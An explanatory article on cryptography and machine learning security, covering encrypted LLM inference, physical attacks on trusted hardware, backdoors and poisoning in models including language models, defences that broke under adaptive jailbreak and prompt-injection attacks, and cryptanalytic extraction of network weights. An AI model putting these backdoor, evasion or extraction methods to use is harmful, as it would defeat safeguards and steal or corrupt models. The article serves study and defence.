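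Each such division also shrinks the modulus, so a ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications before it needs bootstrapping. With the settings used in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), the limit is 13 multiplications in a row. One bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. But a single CKKS ciphertext can hold tens of thousands of numbers, and each operation applies to all of them at once.

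Functions other than addition and multiplication need polynomial approximations, and how accurate these must be depends on the model. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, added random errors to an unencrypted Llama 3 model to see how much it could tolerate. Errors of up to 0.02 in one activation function barely affected how well the model predicted text, whereas earlier work had kept all errors below about 0.00024. With the looser limit, the sum of the polynomial degrees for that function over 32 layers fell from 2,048 to 736. Random errors only imitate those of a real polynomial, so the final model still needs testing.

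The approximation weakens security. A ciphertext contains a list a and the number b = ⟨a, s⟩ + m + e, where s is the secret key, m the message and e the error. Decryption in CKKS returns m + e. Anyone who sees this result can subtract it from b to get ⟨a, s⟩ exactly, which gives a linear equation in s without noise. Gaussian elimination finds s from enough of these equations. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio published this attack in 2021. CKKS had met the usual definition of security against chosen-plaintext attack, but under that definition the adversary never sees a decrypted result. This makes no difference for exact schemes, because the adversary already knows what the result should be. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition in which the adversary also sees decrypted results. In 2022 they and two colleagues used a form of differential privacy to work out how much noise a client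 must add before sharing a decrypted result.

Kanpak and Unat avoid the attack because their client never sends a decrypted result back to the server. CKKS also uses specially structured lattices, and AI systems found new results about these lattices in 2026.

### Language models under encryption

A language model has to run once for every token it generates, and each run passes through dozens of layers. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems for running such models privately. The size of the largest model run under full cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024, then stopped growing.

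The fastest systems use two servers and function secret sharing. Both servers see the sum of each intermediate value and a random mask. Each server also has a single-use key, made in advance by a third party, which turns the masked value into a share of the function's true output. In *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), the servers processed 64 tokens with Llama 3.1 in 10.6 seconds, after receiving 160 GB of key material for that run.

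Systems that use only homomorphic encryption exchange much less data. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) stores earlier intermediate results in encrypted form so the server doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) spreads the work over several graphics processors. It also uses compression to reduce the memory needed for the encrypted computation of an 8-billion-parameter model about a hundredfold, from 112 terabytes.

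The table's figures for PUMA, BumbleBee and SIGMA come from Das, Azad and Saxena. Fan and colleagues developed THEMIS, and Kanpak and Unat developed AR-HE.

| System | Protection | Parameters | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | three servers | 7 billion | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB per token |
| BumbleBee | client and server, mixed methods | 7 billion | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB per token |
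| SIGMA | two servers and a key dealer | 7–13 billion | 23–38 s per run | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys |
| FuseFSS | two servers and a key dealer | 8 billion | 10.6 s per 64-token run | messages, plus 160 GB of keys |
| Cachemir | homomorphic encryption | 8 billion | under 100 s per token | encrypted input and output |
| Cerium | homomorphic encryption | 8 billion | 43 s to process a prompt | encrypted input and output |
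| THEMIS | homomorphic encryption | 8 billion | 366 s to process 128 tokens | encrypted input and output |
| AR-HE | homomorphic encryption, client offline | 0.12 billion | 544 s per token | encrypted input and output |

These figures can't be ranked fairly because some of them leave out the time for preparing keys, and hardware and text lengths differ. Das, Azad and Saxena found that only one of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems they examined could be compared directly, because one of the two teams had rebuilt the other's system. Most of the systems are also designed only for parties that follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should.

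In most homomorphic systems, the client decrypts the scores after every token, picks the next token and encrypts it. AR-HE instead has the server pick the token under encryption. The server computes an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others, then multiplies this list by the model's entire token table, so it never learns which token it chose. Picking tokens this way adds only about 2% to the server's work. Otherwise, the client would have to stay online for 4.7 hours to get 16 tokens from the smallest GPT-2.

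The main bottleneck has moved from the weighted sums to the functions between them. In *MOAI* (2026), three large matrix products take 18 of the roughly 24 seconds per layer for a one-token input. After Cachemir made these products faster, the other functions accounted for more than 70% of the time. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reduced this time by combining two encryption schemes. CKKS computes the many exponentials in softmax efficiently because it handles them all at once. Dividing by their sum requires the reciprocal of a single number, so ROSETTA switches to TFHE for this step. TFHE encrypts one number at a time and can look up a function's value in a table. For 1,024 numbers, softmax took 44 seconds with CKKS alone, 58 seconds with TFHE alone, and 22 seconds with both. Overall, ROSETTA generated tokens 1.5 to 2.1 times faster than Cachemir.

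### Why large services use trusted hardware

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute all rely on trusted hardware. Before sending a prompt, the user's device requests an attestation from the server. This is a statement, signed with a key inside the server's chip, that identifies the software the server is running. The device then encrypts the prompt so that only this software can read it. OpenPCC, an open system described in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), does this by tying the encryption key to the attestation.

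Speed is the main advantage of trusted hardware over homomorphic encryption. In 2025 Marcin Chrapek and colleagues ran complete Llama 2 models in protected environments and measured a loss of throughput below 10% on ordinary processors and of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100. Inference under homomorphic encryption is roughly 10,000 times slower than normal inference. Trusted hardware also runs existing software almost unchanged and can show that the server ran the promised program. Homomorphic encryption hides the data but, as Jayashankar and colleagues note, does not stop a server from returning a wrong result, so a client would also need a proof of inference. Ma and colleagues warn that private inference makes it harder to monitor what people ask a model to do, but a program on trusted hardware can run a safety filter on the decrypted prompt. Running the filter under homomorphic encryption would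 add to an already slow computation.

The protection has failed repeatedly. In 2018 researchers used Foreshadow, an attack on speculative execution, to extract attestation keys from Intel's SGX environment without opening the machine. Intel fixed the flaw, but physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025 researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which all use a small device between the processor and its memory chips. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000.

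WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a well-known weakness of deterministic encryption. The chips use it to protect large memories with little overhead, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An adversary who can have messages encrypted can therefore recognise a repeated message and win the encryption game every time. In TEE.fail, the researchers recorded the encrypted memory traffic while a processor was signing, and worked out its attestation key from the repetitions. The attack worked on current Intel and AMD server chips. Someone with such a key can run ordinary software that reads every prompt while sending users a valid attestation. The researchers also used such a key to pass off unprotected AI workloads as running under Nvidia's confidential computing.

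Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks. That is reasonable if the attacker is a hacker on the internet, but less so if it is the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines. Apple tries to limit the damage from physical attacks by preventing an attacker from steering a particular user's requests to a particular machine, so that opening one server exposes only a random sample of requests.

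Some leaks affect every approach. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that an eavesdropper can often recognise the topic of a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the encrypted packets. Homomorphic encryption makes the computing time independent of the data, but it doesn't hide the length of the prompt or the number of tokens generated from the server.

### When encryption can compete

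Cryptographic methods are already competitive when the computation is small and consists mostly of sums. Apple, for example, uses homomorphic encryption to identify landmarks in people's photos. The phone runs the neural network, the step that takes the most computation, on unencrypted data. It then encrypts the resulting list of numbers and sends it to a server, which compares the encrypted numbers with a database.

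Encrypted inference is also promising for short answers. Processing a 128-token text in 366 seconds costs about 25 cents on a graphics processor rented at $2.50 per hour. That could be acceptable for a hospital that wants a yes-or-no answer about a sensitive note and can wait a few minutes. A 500-token reply at 100 seconds per token would cost about $35 and take 14 hours. Batching requests reduces the average time. NEXUS, another homomorphic system, takes 52 seconds per token when 32 requests share the work, but about 28 minutes for a single request.

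Cachemir would have to become at least several hundred times faster to run a chatbot that writes five tokens per second, roughly as fast as people read. Special chips would provide only part of this speedup, because the graphics processors Jayashankar and colleagues used already come within a factor of 4.4 of the fastest chip design they compared. The rest would have to come from better algorithms and from models designed for encryption, with fewer steps that need long polynomials or bootstrapping. Larger models would increase the speedup needed. Das, Azad and Saxena project that a 70-billion-parameter model would take between two minutes and several hours per token.

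Multi-party computation depends more on the network. For a model of that size, the projected traffic is 18 to 58 GB per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes over a 100-megabit connection. The keys for SIGMA would total about 1.4 terabytes per run and take 20 minutes to transfer on a fast local network. So the servers need to be close together and receive the keys ahead of time, but their operators need to be independent enough that users believe they won't collude. Two companies with machines in the same data centre might meet these requirements, although a single court order or break-in could then reach both.

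Protecting less of the data takes less computation. Some systems encrypt only the sensitive part of a prompt and treat the rest as public, which suits a long contract with a few confidential figures. Shortcuts without a security proof have been less secure. In 2026 researchers recovered model weights from systems that only shuffled the data, and reconstructed users' inputs from systems that split a model between client and server.

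## Working around an impossibility proof: removing backdoors without detecting them

Encrypted inference hides a hospital's questions from the company that runs a model, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor planted by the company that trained the model. Inspecting the model before using it may not reveal the backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test.

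Some watermark researchers responded to the theorem against strong watermarks by assuming a weaker adversary. For backdoors, the most developed response is to weaken the goal, another option that Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan teach. A buyer doesn't need to know whether a model has a backdoor, as long as any backdoor in it no longer works. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Or Zamir, who helped prove the 2022 theorem, compared this to using hand sanitizer without knowing whether your hands are dirty.

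Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax office that buys a model to pick out fraudulent returns. The model is 90% accurate, but its maker secretly sells tax evaders instructions for changing the spelling of their address so that the model passes their return. The office can confirm the 90% on a random sample of returns, but it can't learn from that sample how the model handles the few altered returns.

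### Correcting a program that is sometimes wrong

The cleaning method comes from research on buggy software. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get reliable answers from a program P that should compute a linear function f but is wrong on some unknown inputs. Since f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), one can pick a random r and compute P(x + r) − P(r) instead of P(x).

Take the function 3x₁ + 5x₂ modulo 17. At the input x = (4, 7) the correct value is 13, but suppose P is wrong there. If r is (6, 12), then x + r is (10, 2) modulo 17. P returns 6 for (10, 2) and 10 for (6, 12), and 6 − 10 is −4, which is 13 modulo 17.

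If P is wrong on 5% of inputs, P(r) is wrong with probability 5% for a random r. Adding a fixed x to r modulo 17 gives an input that is just as random, so P(x + r) is also wrong with probability 5%, whatever x is. The difference P(x + r) − P(r) is therefore wrong at most 10% of the time. A majority vote over 15 independent runs gives a wrong answer only if at least eight runs fail, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

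The argument doesn't depend on why P is wrong. An attacker who chooses the bad 5% to target a particular x gains nothing, because the user picks r afterwards. But the error rate must stay below 25%, since otherwise a single run could be wrong half the time.

A function is *randomly self-reducible* if its value at any input can be computed from its values at random inputs. According to *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024), Goldwasser and Micali first defined the property in the 1980s to show that certain ciphers are hard to break on average if the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. The argument that parity with noise has no weak secrets works the same way. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld instead used the property to make a mostly correct program correct on every input.

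Polynomials have the property too. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describes a method that draws a random line through x and queries P at d + 1 other points on it, where d is the polynomial's degree. For example, with x₁x₂ modulo 17, again at (4, 7), a line with steps of (1, 2) next passes through (5, 9), (6, 11) and (7, 13), where the values are 11, 15 and 6. Along a line, this function is a quadratic q, and every quadratic satisfies q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). Here that gives 33 − 45 + 6 = −6, which equals 4 × 7 = 28 modulo 17, since both reduce to 11. If P is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three values are right at least two thirds of the time, so a majority vote works again.

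### Cleaning a model

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat the purchased model as the buggy program. In the version that cleans one answer at a time, the buyer does the following:

1. Test the model on some trustworthy examples to confirm that it is accurate on average.
2. For each input x, pick random inputs that are related to x, and query the model on those.
3. Combine the model's answers into an answer for x.
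4. Repeat this several times and take the median.

The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect. If a tax return's risk score were a linear function of its contents, the evader's altered address would never reach the model.

The definition of success also comes from cryptography. *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026) defines it using a simulator, an algorithm that never sees the suspicious model. The cleaned answers must be nearly the same as the simulator's, so the attacker has almost no influence on them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this guarantee to differential privacy. Cleaning must also take much less work or data than training a new model, because otherwise the buyer could just train a new one.

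The buyer can measure the model's average accuracy, so instead of assuming something about the seller, they only need to assume that the true answers in the data have a suitable structure.

Most models work with real numbers, which makes the random shift harder to use. If inputs range from 0 to 100, x = 90 and r = 50 add up to 140, an input on which nobody has tested the model. Even when x + r stays in range, it is more likely to land in some places than others, and an attacker who knows x can corrupt the model there. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead pick two points on a line through x so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the input range. A linear function changes at a constant rate along the line, so its values at the two points determine its value at x.

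The two points can't be spread evenly along the line. Suppose the inputs fill a ball in 100 dimensions and x is at the centre. Only one part in 2^100 of the ball's volume lies within half a radius of the centre, yet half of all evenly spread points would land there. An attacker could corrupt this region without measurably reducing accuracy. When the points follow the correct distribution, half of them lie more than 99.3% of the way from the centre to the surface.

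This makes the answer less precise. Suppose the two points are at 99.3% and 98.0% of the radius, and the model's answers there are each off by up to 0.001. Extending the line back to the centre can turn these errors into one of about 0.15. The proof allows errors to grow by a factor of up to 20n for n input variables, or 2,000 for n = 100. But the number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the buyer needs data only for the accuracy test. Training a new linear model would take at least about n examples.

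The attacker can still choose the answer within this margin of error. If the noise in the real data is harmless, a second version of the method can use clean examples to estimate the attacker's bias and subtract it.

### Which functions the proofs cover

There are proofs for three kinds of true answer.

| The true answers are close to | What the buyer gets | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| a linear function of n real numbers | one clean answer at a time | errors can grow by a factor of 20n |
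| a polynomial of degree d in n real numbers | one clean answer at a time | errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, ignoring constants |
| a function of bits built from parities with large weights | a whole clean model | the original model must almost never be wrong |

The method for functions of bits works because every such function is a weighted sum of parities. If we write bits as +1 and −1, the majority of three bits is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), where x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₁x₂x₃ are the parities. If a model is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of its weights differs from the correct one by at most 0.02. The four nonzero weights therefore stay at least 0.48 in size, and all others are at most 0.02. An algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin developed for cryptography finds the parities with large weights by querying the model. The buyer keeps only the list of these parities and measures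 their weights again on clean examples, so the attacker controls neither the list nor the weights.

The suspicious model is valuable here because it answers queries, whereas finding the right parities from random examples alone can be very slow, as with parity with noise. But the proof holds only if the model makes very few mistakes. For decision trees with up to ten yes-or-no questions, some weights can be as small as 0.002, and the model may be wrong on only about one input in 38 million.

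These conditions apply to the true answers, not to the model's design. The method uses only a network's outputs, so it could clean a deep network trained to predict a linear quantity. But people mostly use deep networks for tasks with no known structure of this kind. Adding two photographs pixel by pixel gives a blur, and nobody knows a formula that derives the label of one photograph from the labels of random others. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a simple region, but a uniformly random image looks like static, and a classifier's answers on static are meaningless. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

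Removing a backdoor this way always requires some structure in the true answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if those answers are completely random, a query to the model is no more useful than another clean example, so cleaning can't beat retraining. Part of the loss of precision for polynomials is also unavoidable. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, the polynomial (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the centre, is below 0.01 on about 99.5% of the volume but equals 1 at the centre. A model that always answers 0 would therefore look accurate whether the true function is this polynomial or zero, so its answers can't be used to determine the correct value at the centre.

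Researchers are searching for more functions with the right structure. Erata and colleagues built a system in which a language model proposes reductions and other software checks them, and it found reductions for 64 of 80 mathematical functions. A simpler version without the language model found the first known reduction for the sigmoid, a function many neural networks use. This reduction computes the sigmoid's value at x from its values at x + r and r, for example 3/4 from 6/7 and 2/3. But a network combines thousands of such functions with learned weights, and having a reduction for each function doesn't provide one for the whole network.

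Randomized smoothing, an older defence, works with any classifier. It classifies many copies of the input, each with small random changes, and returns the most common label. This can disable a trigger that only works when it is exact. But Alam and Saalmann point out that an attacker can corrupt the model on all inputs close to the target. Self-correction avoids this problem because its queries can land anywhere in the input space.

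### Is mitigation easier than detection?

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies a related setting in which the trainer is honest and the attacker only submits inputs, such as altered images or jailbreaks. A detector must flag the inputs that the model gets wrong, while a mitigator can either flag them or answer them correctly itself. Both must leave most ordinary inputs unflagged.

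For classification, detection is provably possible exactly when mitigation is. Anyone with a detector can mitigate by using the model's answer only when the detector doesn't flag the input. A mitigator can be turned into a detector by flagging every input where the mitigator and the model disagree. Each input has only one correct label, so if the mitigator is right, a disagreement means the model is wrong.

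This fails for models that generate text, because two good translations of a sentence usually differ and the detector would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that several advanced cryptographic tools exist. The task's questions vary in difficulty, which encryption can hide, and harder ones take more training examples to answer. The mitigator collects fresh examples after training, but needs only about the square root of the number used in training. For a model trained on a million examples, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants. A detector can't tell a question that is too hard from an ordinary one, even with far more examples than that. In a related result, Ball and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient input filters can't catch every harmful prompt.

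The task is artificial, but it gives a theoretical reason to use more computation when a model answers. Experimental results are mixed. Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models resist many kinds of attack better when they compute for longer, with some exceptions. In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested image defences that do extra computation on each input and found that none was more robust than ordinary defences.

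### Weaker attackers and defences without proofs

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) weakens both the defender's goal and the adversary. The defender only has to decide whether one particular input sets off a backdoor, and the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power can then succeed if the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs. This share has to be smaller for more complex classes of functions. Cryptography again makes defense impossible in some cases when the defender has to be efficient.

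*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The attacker labels the examples using a secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If training makes the model follow this rule, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. By Valiant's argument, the defender couldn't learn a pseudorandom rule, but training couldn't install one either.

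Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule came from a variant of LWE, both stayed at chance. The theorem doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because the attacker in that result controls more than the labels. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. These may come from deliberate testing or an earlier incident, but an attacker can make them rare. A defender who reconstructs the rule still has to remove the backdoor.

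In practice, people usually try to remove backdoors by training the model further on clean data, which comes with no guarantee. In *TARE* (2026), attacks still worked after this training 1.5% of the time on backdoors from a standard benchmark, but 36.9% of the time on backdoors the researchers had planted themselves. Another method, NAD, trains the suspect model to imitate a "teacher" network that should be clean. At first, it removed none of 14 backdoors. The researchers then noticed that their teacher still had the backdoor, and after they fixed this, NAD removed 13 of the 14. They could measure these failures because they knew the triggers, but someone who buys a model doesn't know them.

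## Testing by attack: extracting networks, and borrowed defences that broke

Most methods for removing backdoors have no proof that they work. The main evidence for such a defence is that attacks on it have failed, but this is weak evidence if the attackers didn't know how the defence worked. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle.

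A key is short and random, and its owner can replace it in seconds. Thousands of people may use the same cipher, so its design will leak sooner or later, and replacing it takes years. When a design is public, outsiders can also try to break it, and if they fail for long enough, users have some reason to trust it.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers with a background in computer security brought Kerckhoffs's principle into AI security, where it became the demand that defences be tested against *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting altered images and bypassed all of them with attacks that took the detector into account.

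A year later, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained why so many defences had looked strong. An attacker normally finds a harmful change by computing the gradient, which shows how the classifier's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Changing a pixel from 110 to 111 then has no effect, because both round to 96. The gradient is zero, so a standard attack fails. But changing it from 110 to 113 makes it round to 128, so harmful changes still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

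Athalye and colleagues called this effect "obfuscated gradients". Seven of the nine defences they examined from one conference relied on it. Their adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

The same thing has since happened with language models. In 2025 researchers from several AI companies and universities tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

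Like a privacy audit, an adaptive attack can show that a defence fails but can't show that it works. How good a test it is also depends on how hard the attacker tried, and researchers who test their own defence have little reason to try very hard.

### What counts as a break

Cryptographers also have a stricter definition of failure. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, that takes about 2^126.1 operations for a 128-bit key. Trying every key takes 2^128, so the attack is less than four times faster. At a billion billion operations per second, it would still take about three trillion years. AES stayed in use, but cryptographers count the attack as an academic break because it is faster than trying every key.

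In machine learning, partial robustness counts as progress. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one of the defences that survived the 2018 study classified 47% of images correctly under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. By 2024 the best classifiers had reached about 74%, but an attacker still succeeds on about one image in four. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten images has about a 95% chance of fooling the classifier at least once.

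Some of this difference is justified. Cryptographers can choose a longer key, while nobody knows a setting that makes an image classifier ten times harder to fool. Partial robustness can also be useful, for instance in a spam filter, where each failed attempt costs the spammer money. It is much less useful when an attacker can retry for free and needs to succeed only once.

The standard for a successful attack is higher for model theft than for ciphers. A cipher counts as broken if someone can tell its output from random data, even without learning any of the key. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) point out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that a similar result about a neural network would interest nobody, since its output isn't supposed to look random. An attack on a model's secrecy has to recover actual parameters.

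### Finding a neuron by its bend

Many companies keep their models' weights secret and only let customers send queries. Encrypted inference protects the weights during the computation but still gives customers the answers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov argued that recovering the weights from these answers is a problem for cryptanalysts. As in Rivest's comparison, the weights correspond to the key, and querying the model corresponds to a chosen-plaintext attack. Cipher designers spent decades learning to resist such attacks, whereas neural network designers mostly aim for accuracy.

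Their method resembles differential cryptanalysis, which Eli Biham and Adi Shamir invented around 1990 to attack the cipher DES. According to Picek (2025), in *AI to the Rescue*, the attacker encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and looks for an output difference that occurs unusually often. With a neural network, the attacker compares the answers to two nearly identical inputs to find the slope of the network's output.

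The simplest case is a network with one input and one hidden neuron:

f(x) = 2·max(0, 3x − 6) + 1

The attacker sees only the answers. The answer is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the slope there is 0. The answers at x = 3 and x = 4 are 7 and 13, so the slope there is 6, and the line through these points is 6x − 11. The two lines meet where 6x − 11 = 1, so the bend is at x = 2, where the neuron switches on.

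The attacker now knows that the hidden neuron switches at x = 2 and changes the slope by 6, so f(x) = 6·max(0, x − 2) + 1. The original weights were 3 and 2 rather than 1 and 6, but the attacker cannot learn this from queries because both versions give the same answer for every input.

With more inputs, the attacker measures the change in slope in each direction. If the neuron computes max(0, 3x − y − 6) and the output weight is again 2, the slope changes by 6 in the x direction and by −2 in the y direction. The neuron's weights are therefore in the ratio 3 to −1, which researchers call the neuron's *signature*.

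A deep network has bends from all its layers, mixed together. To tell them apart, Carlini and colleagues compute a signature for every bend as if it came from the first layer. Two bends from the same first-layer neuron give the same signature, while signatures from deeper neurons usually match no others. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way.

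This method recovered a network with 100,480 parameters, trained to read handwritten digits, from about 3 million queries (2^21.5) in under an hour. On any input, the copy's answer differed from the original's by at most 2^−25, or about 0.00000003. Deeper networks were harder to extract because errors grow from layer to layer. An error of one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which could make the third layer unrecoverable. Carlini and colleagues therefore added a step that doubles the number of correct digits before the attack continues to the next layer.

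### The missing signs

A signature leaves one bit unknown for each neuron, its sign. If the slope is 4 to the left of a bend and 10 to the right, a neuron that adds 6 may have switched on, or one that adds −6 may have switched off. In the one-neuron example, the flat side shows where the neuron is off, but in a larger network other neurons contribute to the slope on both sides. The 2020 attack generally had to try every combination of signs in a layer, or 2^256 combinations for 256 neurons.

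*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, including Shamir, 2023) describes a way to determine each sign separately. The attacker starts at a neuron's bend and nudges the input in a direction that affects this neuron much more than the others, then in the opposite direction. The output usually moves more on the side where the neuron is on, because the neuron blocks the change when it is off. A single comparison can mislead, so the attacker combines the results from 200 bends. For a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters, finding all the signs would take about half an hour on a 256-core computer.

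Canales-Martínez and colleagues appeared to have extracted a fairly large network, but they had assumed that the attacker already knew the signatures. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice nobody had recovered signatures much beyond the third layer. Some bends from deeper layers match each other and were mistaken for neurons of the layer under attack. In other cases the attacker's equations have more than one solution, and the old method picked a wrong one.

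Liu and colleagues fixed both problems and carried out a complete attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the attack took about 930 million queries and 20 hours. It recovered 99.9% of the weights that matter, but the copy was complete for only 73% of the input space. One missing weight can affect a large share of inputs, so the percentage of recovered weights is a poor measure of how good the copy is. With 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped making progress at the seventh layer.

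### Stealing a network from its labels

Many services return only a label, such as "dog", which hides the slopes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Yi Chen and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack for this setting, but it took exponential time, and the networks in the experiments had at most four hidden neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) presented a much faster attack that uses the shape of the boundary between two labels.

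Suppose a classifier receives two numbers, x and y, and answers "dog" if y is greater than 2·max(0, 3x − 6) + 1 and "cat" otherwise. The boundary between the labels is flat up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 6, the same bend as in the earlier example. To find the boundary's height at x = 3, the attacker starts with a "cat" at y = 0 and a "dog" at y = 16, and repeatedly tests the midpoint. After 30 queries they know the height, 7, to within about 0.00000002. With numerical answers, they would have learned the height in a single query.

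Carlini and colleagues reported extracting a network with 935,370 parameters this way. But Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) note in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that, for trained networks, the step that finds the signs had used the network's internal values, which a real attacker can't see. A later demonstration didn't use these values, but its network was specially constructed rather than trained.

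Some neurons are also nearly always on, so they hardly ever produce a bend. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by the same three researchers, shows that the number of queries needed to catch such a neuron switching grows exponentially with depth. If the attacker ignores the neuron, the error spoils the extraction of later layers. The researchers instead work out the neuron's effect from bends in the next layer.

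In 2026 Ito and colleagues combined this with a new way to find signs that reuses data the attacker already has, and carried out the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. It needed 5.3 billion queries (2^32.3) for networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, which have only about 13,500 parameters, and 106 billion (2^36.6) for networks with six hidden layers. At 1,000 queries per second, collecting the data would take about two months for the smaller networks and more than three years for the larger ones. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random inputs, but Ito and colleagues did not report this figure for real images.

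| Attack | Year | Answers seen | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 2020 | numbers | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,480 | 2^21.5 | exponential time for signs in most deeper networks |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 2023 | numbers | 8 of 256 | 1.25 million | – | finds only the signs |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2024 | labels | 3 of 256, 1 of 64 | 935,370 | – | signs found with internal values |
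| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | numbers | 8 of 8 | about 25,000 | about 2^29.8 | complete for 73% of the input space |
| Ito and colleagues | 2026 | labels | 4 or 6 of 16 | about 14,000 | 2^32.3 or 2^36.6 | number of queries |

The largest networks in the table are therefore not the ones that somebody actually stole from start to finish using only queries.

### Why extraction works, and where it stops

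These attacks don't contradict the theorems on unlearnable functions, some of which apply even if the learner can choose its queries. Those theorems concern the hardest functions in a class and inputs made of bits, while the attacks succeed on ordinary trained networks and can use any real number as an input. Being able to use real numbers makes a big difference. In 2025 David Gerault, Anna Hambitzer, Eyal Ronen and Shamir showed that if someone builds AES as a neural network in the natural way, an attacker can recover the key by submitting "bits" that are neither 0 nor 1. They recovered all 1,000 random keys they tried. They also described a way to build such networks securely.

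The comparison with ciphers fails at the same point. Cipher designers ensure that changing one bit of the message affects the whole output unpredictably. The output of a network built from functions like max(0, x) changes linearly with small changes to the input, and the attacker measures this linear response. Attackers who can't choose their own queries lose most of this advantage. In 1993 Avrim Blum and Rivest published a proof that deciding whether even a three-neuron network fits a given set of examples is NP-complete.

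Researchers have been removing the attacks' other assumptions one at a time. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds the size of each layer by trying 1, 2, 3 neurons and so on. If the attacker guesses ten and the layer has eight, the weights recovered for the next layer end in two zeros. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extends the attacks to smooth activation functions, which have no sharp bends but are nearly straight outside a narrow region.

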